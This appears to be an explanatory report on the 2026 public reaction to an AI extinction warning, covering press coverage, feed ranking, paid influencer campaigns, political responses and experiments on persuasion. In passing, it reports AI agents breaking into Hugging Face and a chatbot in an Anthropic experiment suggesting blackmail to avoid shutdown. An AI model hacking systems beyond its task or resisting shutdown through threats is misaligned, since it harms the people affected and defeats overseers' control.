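Bode was the harshest critic of the coverage. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he complained that the press had spread an unsubstantiated claim by people without the experience or credentials to make it. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he accused journalists of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He objected that the New York Times presented Coxon's resignation as a brave rebellion, although Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and offered "zero evidence". Bode thinks doomsday stories let news organisations chase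 clicks without challenging the powerful. He would rather they reported on regulators that no longer function and companies that use AI to deny people health care.

Others made parts of the same complaint. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for a group that campaigns against the harms of AI, said journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". The Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) argued more mildly that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

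The best reply is that the warning was news whether or not it was correct. If a senior engineer at an aircraft manufacturer said there was a 10% chance that its new plane would crash, reporters would be right to publish that before checking the calculations. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave a comparable warning about the risk AI poses to the whole human race.

Bode also argues against a claim that is easier to dismiss than the one Coxon made. Coxon, who had spent more than two years at OpenAI before his four months at Anthropic, was worried about capable systems that nobody can control. Such a system wouldn't need to be aware of anything, just as a program can break into a hospital's network without knowing what a hospital is. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Bode calls the fear of automated hacking "broadly authentic". The break-in shows AI systems doing serious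 damage that nobody asked for, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

Some of the coverage was sceptical. Within two days, Forlini complained in Fortune that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Axios asked Coxon about his shares, and Gizmodo called him a "doomlord".

But Bode and Jones have a point. Reporters seem to have spent more effort on who Coxon was and what he might gain than on how AI would kill people. Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement, and an interviewer could have asked him what would move it to 5% or 20%. Jones goes too far when he says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably mostly because of AI, is at least some evidence.

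#### No count yet

No one seems to have systematically studied the coverage since September 2026. Piper and Pearman's paper came out in October but only covers articles up to September 2024, and CARMA's analysis only covers articles up to June 2026. Claims about how the press as a whole behaved that autumn are therefore based on individual examples.

Anyone who does the count will need to measure volume as well as tone. The Fox columnist didn't think most of the media had joined the doomsayers, but thought "the sheer volume of coverage has fueled the sense of an impending crisis". If news organisations published five times as many AI stories as usual, and 3% of them still mentioned extinction, there would be five times as many stories mentioning extinction, but a study that reported only the share wouldn't show the increase.

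## How do social media, paid creators and politicians amplify or dampen it?

Software on X and TikTok ranks posts mostly by predicting which ones people will react to, so a warning about AI can reach a hundred million people without anyone at the company choosing to show it to them. Campaigners on both sides pay creators to make posts that will rank well, and politicians post to their own large followings.

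### How a feed picks its posts

Platforms change their formulas often, but the basic method is well known. When someone opens the app, the software collects posts they might want to see. For each post, it estimates how likely the person is to like it, reply, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company chose, adds the results to get the post's score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

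Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply or share is worth 10. These numbers are invented, as are the posts:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply or share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New paper reports modest progress on AI safety" | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| "The people building AI think it could kill us" | 4% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |
| "Another AI doomer predicts the robot apocalypse" | 6% | 2.5% | 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31 |

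The warning gets fewer likes than the calm post but scores more than three times as high because people argue about it. A reply of "this is nonsense" earns as many points as "this is terrifying". The mocking post does nearly as well for the same reason. If its writer quotes the warning, everyone who sees the joke also sees the warning, so mockery can help a claim spread even while making it less believable.

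Early reactions also change the later estimates. If the first few hundred readers reply more than the software predicted, it shows the post to more people, who add more reactions.

Creators learn from what gets views. Drew Spartz, a YouTuber who covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. It might have taken off without the new title, but Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI could take over the world, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

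Researchers have tested feeds more carefully on politics. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking showed several hundred users in early 2023 with the posts a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were.

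Together, the two studies suggest that feed ranking changes what people see more easily than what they believe, at least about party politics, where most adults made up their minds long ago. Neither study covered AI. Opinions about AI seem less settled, so feeds might influence them more.

### Paying to spread the warning

For about a decade, the wealthy donors behind the AI safety movement focused on elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, which helped people worried about extinction find jobs in AI labs, think tanks and the federal government. Groups in the movement have recently begun paying for videos.

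ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel run by Hank Green, which got 1.8 million. Many of those viewers would probably have watched whatever SciShow published that day, so the episode's view count reflects the size of Green's audience more than public interest in AI risk.

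Green told the newspaper that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so he isn't an obvious spokesman for ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 projects through a programme for digital media, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month.

Other groups train creators. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, required experienced creators to devote 60% of their content during those weeks to AI's impact on society. That content could cover workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

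In July 2026, nearly 60 people moved to Berkeley for a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares runs, provided part of the funding. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, fellows lived rent-free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they weren't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

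The organisers tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to mention AI. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would even encourage videos that argued against taking extinction seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one that did. Fellows don't need a script if they already admire the organisers when they apply, and then spend a month living with them and meeting AI safety experts.

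The most popular video in the programme's feed was a joke about best friends and an ex-boyfriend. The most successful post about AI that Transformer describes, by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, debunked false claims about how much water data centres use and got more than 6 million views. So one of the organisations most alarmed about AI helped fund a defence of the AI industry against a popular complaint. The post also shows that reassuring content can do well in a feed, perhaps when it corrects a claim people have heard repeatedly.

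Most of the fellows didn't go viral. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored them, suspects such a programme can only reach people who already agree with its founders, because it avoids the moral arguments that move the left or the right.

### Paying to promote American AI

Wired investigated a campaign on the other side. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises its findings about Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The super PAC started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from technology investors and executives. The nonprofit reportedly paid influencers to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress could threaten Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security. Wired reported a price of about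 $5,000 for a TikTok video.

These videos make people afraid of losing to China, which gives even those who are frightened of AI a reason to oppose slowing it down. The videos therefore don't have to claim that AI is safe. The CBS poll in September found that many Americans already hold both views.

Each side accuses the other of faking popular support. The investor Marc Andreessen described the movement behind Plz Don't Kill Us as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". A couple of weeks earlier, his own firm had finished running an eight-week bootcamp for content creators. When Transformer asked one of the Berkeley fellows about the charge of manufacturing a movement, he replied, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure." (Transformer isn't a neutral observer either. Its publisher trains and funds journalists, which the article lists among earlier efforts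 by the AI safety movement to inform the public.)

#### Comparing the campaigns

ControlAI has the better record on disclosure so far. It talks openly about its sponsorships and released its embarrassing viewing figures, whereas IBTimes UK describes the Build American AI campaign as secret. But disclosure in a newspaper interview doesn't help someone scrolling through TikTok. Both groups should have to show on the video itself who paid for it.

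The campaigns also differ in how much they ask of creators. Build American AI reportedly encouraged a particular message. Frame set a quota for a broad subject, and Plz Don't Kill Us set only a deadline. But Transformer's reporter found that looser rules don't guarantee more varied opinions.

Reach is harder to compare. A sponsored ControlAI video can get more than a million views, but a fair comparison would also need view counts for the videos that Build American AI paid for. One of the Berkeley organisers hoped to get more views per dollar than ordinary advertising would, which is a sensible way to compare adverts, but none of these figures is evidence that anyone changed their mind.

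### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, claims that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relies on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The largest by far is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds. Others include Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud.

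The funding exists, but the billion covers research on existential risk as well as publicity about it. Open Philanthropy has paid for technical alignment research, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and studying why a model deceives its users is an ineffective way to publicise the risk.

As evidence that the money worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that the figures in the same poll were 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, and American donors are unlikely to have caused similar pessimism there.

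Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another objection, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about what the billionaires fear. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, supports him, finding that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If there was a propaganda campaign to make people fear extinction, it seems to have been very ineffective.

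Both replies are stronger for 2025 than for autumn 2026, when 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. Years of grants could have paid for the books, researchers and organisations that journalists turned to once the public became interested. This effect would be real, but much slower and less direct than the one Sacks describes.

Others in the industry have accused people alarmed about AI of encouraging violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Campaigners have good reason to be careful about how they talk, but the attack doesn't show whether they overestimate the risk.

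### The president calls it a hoax

Donald Trump went further than Sacks on 14 September, six days after Coxon's thread. On Truth Social, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was "even wilder" than the Russia investigation. In another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, he said the people warning about AI had also warned about climate change and would turn out to be working for people who don't have America's interests in mind.

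Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that this put a complicated argument about technology into a form that Trump's supporters knew well. They could pick a side without having an opinion on alignment. The same day, Trump phoned in to a conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the call on stage. Trump repeated that the whole thing was a hoax. But CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* also quotes him as saying that "we have to be a little bit careful", which seems to concede that there is some risk.

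Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, offered a milder interpretation. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that he told journalists the president used "hoax" to mean the claim that everyone will be dead within ten years. Many alarmed researchers would reject that claim too. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade thinks we will probably avoid it. Johnson didn't address their reason for alarm, which is that 10% is far too high for that kind of risk.

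It is hard to tell whether Trump persuaded anyone. In the ABC poll the following month, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction, but no earlier poll used the same question. Some Republicans in Congress, including Ted Cruz, kept working on safety bills.

Politicians have also amplified the alarm. Bernie Sanders made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, and later cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. Before September, the cause had unusually mixed political support. The Future of Life Institute listed Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Sanders among the endorsers of a shared set of AI priorities. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit on AI and civil rights, thinks the money on both sides has since polarised the subject, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or push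 back against it.

### Was the Coxon thread orchestrated?

Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In suggested that the reaction to Coxon was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the elections and to the threat from open-source AI. Parker Thayer, an investigative journalist, had already called it a sophisticated public relations campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Most of their evidence is about timing. The table combines times from *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by Amuse on X that takes Sacks's side, with Thayer's claims as repeated by PJ Media (2026).

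| US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 7:46 pm | The Wall Street Journal publishes its story about the resignation |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts the thread from an account with almost no history |
| By about 8:19 pm | Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo quote it |
| About 8:31 pm | Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving is the 14th person to quote it |
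| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backs the warning |

The Journal's story is good evidence of planning, because the paper could hardly have quoted Coxon on his resignation unless he or someone acting for him had spoken to it in advance. The All-In hosts concluded that the Journal had agreed to hold the story until he posted and then published too early, according to Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), which translates their remarks into French. They are probably right, but one person can arrange that with an email, and people who resign in protest often arrange press coverage in advance.

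#### The first people to share it

Thayer asks how likely it is that the first three people to quote the post would all work for organisations with the same donor. That donor is Tallinn, who also led Anthropic's first large funding round. Amuse on X lists grants recommended in 2025 by a fund associated with him, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. A third grant, of $1.635 million, was for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, so his link to Tallinn is less direct.

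The odds that three such organisations would all have Tallinn's support by chance depend on what share of them he funds. If he funds half, it would happen one time in eight, and if he funds 80%, about half the time. A few donors pay for much of this field, and people who work on AI policy are the most likely to notice a post about it on a Tuesday evening. The Journal's story had been out for 18 minutes by then, so they could easily have been looking for Coxon's account.

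(Thayer got the names of the first three from Grok, a chatbot, so the order may not be exact. Amuse on X also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.)

Thayer also found that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's philanthropies. This undermines one popular version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer became alarmed by his own work. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he joined either lab and chose his timing with its help. Goertzel, also an AI researcher, still thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

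#### The public relations firm

More serious evidence appeared on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. That day, Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out".

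RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argues that this answer can't be true, and it is hard to defend if the report is accurate. Coxon may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign, or the firm may have got involved only after the interview. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires. He told the Washington Post more specifically that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement *before* he posted it. He also admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did so afterwards.

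The email shows much what we would expect if the help began only after the post spread. In that case, a stranger's post would take off overnight, his phone would fill with requests, and by morning a firm that already represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI would offer to handle them. The group chat would also explain some of the early sharing. Advance planning would leave different evidence, such as drafts edited by other people, or interviews booked before anyone outside the plan knew about the resignation.

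Pirate Wires claims to have found something of the second kind. It says DEY. booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew the announcement was coming, and Coxon's statement to the Post would be hard to believe. But the claim comes from a single source, according to the publication's own post, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The date on one of those bookings would do much to settle whether the firm knew beforehand.

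Even a carefully planned launch wouldn't explain the size of the response. ControlAI's best sponsored video got about 1% as many views as Coxon's thread, and most of the creators in Berkeley got far fewer. If the movement could produce 170 million views whenever it wanted, it would presumably have done so before. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires report doesn't challenge what Coxon said about the risk. How he publicized his warning has no bearing on whether it is correct.

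## Do warnings change what people believe?

Warnings about AI change some people's answers, but in the best experiments the changes are small. Headlines about human extinction made readers slightly more likely to think AI could cause it, and didn't clearly reduce their worry about the harms AI causes now. Telling people that human-level AI would arrive sooner had very little effect.

In these experiments, researchers choose at random who sees the warning. Apart from chance differences, the groups should otherwise be alike, so if their answers differ afterwards, what they read probably caused the difference.

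### Extinction headlines and present harms

Nirit Weiss-Blatt and other critics complain that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total, most of them American.

One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups. Depending on the experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

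The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. This is about the same as one reader in four moving up a point while the rest did not change. On a ten-point scale in June, ratings rose by 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance.

The distraction claim is about the other ratings, those of AI's immediate harms:

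| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | No |

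The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven estimates are increases, the opposite of what distraction would cause, although four of them come from the same June participants. The best evidence for distraction is the fall in perceived impact in May. But the June experiment, which was larger, found a small rise, and the average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, too small to matter much even if it were real.

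In the survey reported in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Americans who agreed with one statement about AI's risks tended to agree with the others. On a scale from −3 to +3, agreement averaged 1.2 for the statement that AI poses significant danger and 1.4 for concerns about things like bias and privacy.

Warnings about extinction could still distract governments. A voter can worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but a senator who spends an afternoon at a hearing on rogue AI has less time for other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present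 problems".

### Does a nearer date worry people more?

If people are calm because they think AGI is far away, telling them it is close should alarm them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group got no date.

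Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group. But shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern, and none of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or paying for retraining.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. They may be right, but one date can pass a significance threshold that another narrowly misses even when their effects are similar. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the worry was about the next ten years, and someone who takes a forecast of 2060 literally has no reason to worry more about that period. Perhaps people mostly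 reacted to the list of threatened professions, which included software engineers, teachers and nurses, and paid little attention to the date.

Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", yet the format of a poll question can apparently shift by decades the public's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Both can be true because people can recognize an expert's forecast and decide not to believe it, whereas a question's format influences them without their noticing.

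The experiment was about losing a job. A warning that AI may kill everyone by a given year might work differently, and nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomly varies the year.

#### Close in time or close to home

Predicting an earlier date may also do little to make a danger feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own life in a possible future, with an AI system suggesting the next few words. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

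Writing the story made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy views more for satellites than for science funding. Compared with reading the expert's story, the effect on policy views was 0.54 standard deviations for satellites, enough to lift a typical person above about 70% of the comparison group. For science funding, it was only 0.16 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about 56%. Compared with unrelated writing, the science funding effect was even smaller and not statistically significant.

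Neither topic was AI risk. But Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to produce the bigger change because the subject is less polarising. People who knew less about either issue also tended to change more. If AI works the same way, personal warnings will have the most effect on people who haven't yet taken a side.

### Which warnings people find convincing

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

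This method measures which messages people prefer to hear. A message about children could win every comparison without changing anyone's mind, because most people already want to protect children. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade a lot of people. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to pressure politicians over AI, and for that purpose a popular message may be more useful than one that changes beliefs.

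The test also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

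The result fits the idea that real incidents made the autumn's warnings more believable, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect because Engagious changed other things between the rounds. In the second script, Engagious also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. A better test would have been to play both scripts in the same week to randomly chosen groups.

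Participants in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern but did not change policy views. Both results suggest that fear of AI and support for regulating it are less closely connected than campaigners might assume.

Less is known about which messengers are convincing. Research publicised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2025 found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that opinions of AI scientists depended less on politics. An AI professor may therefore start with less goodwill than a climatologist, but also be less likely to lose listeners over party politics. To find out who persuades people, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a lab employee, a professor or a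 senator.

### Before and after a talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their average probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

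Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look much larger because people chose from seven ranges, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
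| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably changed most because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among experts amounts to just two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments could have made some people feel they had known less beforehand.

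People who spend an evening at a talk with a title like that may be easier to persuade than most. This audience was certainly unusual. In 2023, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5%. The comparison also leaves out half of the roughly 180 people who attended, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise falls from 6.4 points to 4.4.

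There was also no control group. Random changes of mind would go in both directions about equally often, so they can't easily explain 29 rises and 6 falls. But some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even anonymously, or reached a higher number just by thinking about the question for an hour. The organisers could have created a control group by giving out seats by lottery and asking the people who missed out the same questions that night.

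In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether articles that describe AI in human terms change readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Those readers became more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

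The change in answers about society is fairly convincing because people answered the same question twice. On safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, so any change could come from the questions. Hundreds of other participants answered the same two sets of questions before and after reading neutral articles. Subtracting their change from the Doomsday readers' change would have given a better estimate, but the published test uses only the Doomsday readers.

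None of these three studies shows whether an effect fades within days or lasts for years. Kestin and Soares surveyed people on the same evening, Hou and colleagues in a single session, and Menon and Zhang only once.

### Polls around a news event

When a big story breaks, pollsters often compare their latest result with the one before it. A rise in worry between the two polls does not by itself show that the story caused it.

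Survey answers can also change because the question was reworded. Americans' forecasts of when AI would become sentient changed significantly between 2021 and 2023. During that time ChatGPT came out, but the researchers also reworded the question, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* advises caution about the result.

Even when two polls use identical wording, comparing them can't separate the effect of one event from that of everything else that happened between them. Between the Reuters/Ipsos polls of August and September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. Any of these could have affected the answers, as could people's own experience with AI at work.

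Comparing people who saw the coverage with people who didn't is no better by itself. Suppose a pollster asks the same people in August and September whether AI threatens human survival, and gets these invented results:

| | August | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the coverage | 52% | 57% | +5 |
| Didn't see it | 38% | 41% | +3 |

The two groups were 14 points apart in August, before there was any coverage to see, and 16 points apart in September. The increase of about 2 points can be attributed to the coverage only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, since people who follow the news will also have seen Trump's posts.

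An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon, many people took his post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing before the company's stock market launch. If the post frightened some readers and made others more cynical, a poll might show no change.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Given the timing, the stories probably prompted the searches. But someone who searches for AI regulation may support it, oppose it or just be researching the topic.

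A new experiment on Coxon's thread would come too late for most Americans, because much of the control group would already have heard the warning. The best remaining evidence may be in a poll that happened to be under way on 8 September. The pollster could compare people interviewed just before the thread with people interviewed just after, when little else had changed. However, people who answer a survey late often differ from those who answer early.

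## Why do some researchers think AGI is not close?

Some researchers find the warnings premature because they think today's AI lacks abilities that AGI would need, though Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy each stress a different one. Other sceptics accept that AI does very well on tests but doubt that the tests measure useful work, or that AI can speed up its own development enough to gain the missing abilities soon.

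### No model of the world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. He thinks language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, won't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good world model, an internal picture of how things behave. Someone with one can predict that a full cup will spill if they run with it, and can plan by trying out actions in their head.

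Text conveys knowledge of the physical world badly because people don't write most of it down. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found some support for his view in 2024. They trained a model on taxi routes through Manhattan, and it learned which turns usually follow which well enough to give almost perfect directions, but it didn't learn an accurate map of the city. The street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

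Other experiments, however, show that predicting sequences can produce a world model, at least for a small, tidy world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it had built an internal representation of the board. When they edited that representation, the model's moves changed to fit the new position. It is still unclear how good a model of the real world this kind of training produces, but LeCun's alternative has achieved less so far. In 2025 his team at Meta trained a system on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan how to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar labs. That is impressive with so little robot data, but it is a long way from AGI.

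### Trouble with unfamiliar cases

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases like those they trained on and fail unpredictably on others. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A child would have grasped the rule "copy what you see", but the network could copy its training examples correctly without learning that rule.

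Much more capable systems can have the same problem. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a strategy that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. A decent amateur could easily beat the strategy, and one of the researchers, himself an amateur, learned to use it to defeat KataGo. KataGo isn't a language model, but its weakness hadn't shown up in its games against strong players.

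A common reply is that fewer and fewer cases are unfamiliar. A model trained on most of what people have written, and then on millions of practice problems, will rarely be given an everyday task unlike anything in its training. This reply is good for routine office work but weaker for scientific research, where the important cases are new almost by definition.

Marcus also looks for evidence in the job market. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he describes a "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly rehire people. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now want more staff because of AI's costs and limitations. But according to the same report, many firms had held back on hiring partly because of the economy, so a recovery in hiring is weak evidence about what AI can do.

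### No learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that language models don't keep learning after training. A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, hears about them and has mostly stopped making them by the third month. A chatbot can use a correction within a conversation, but its underlying network doesn't change, so by default the next conversation starts without the correction.

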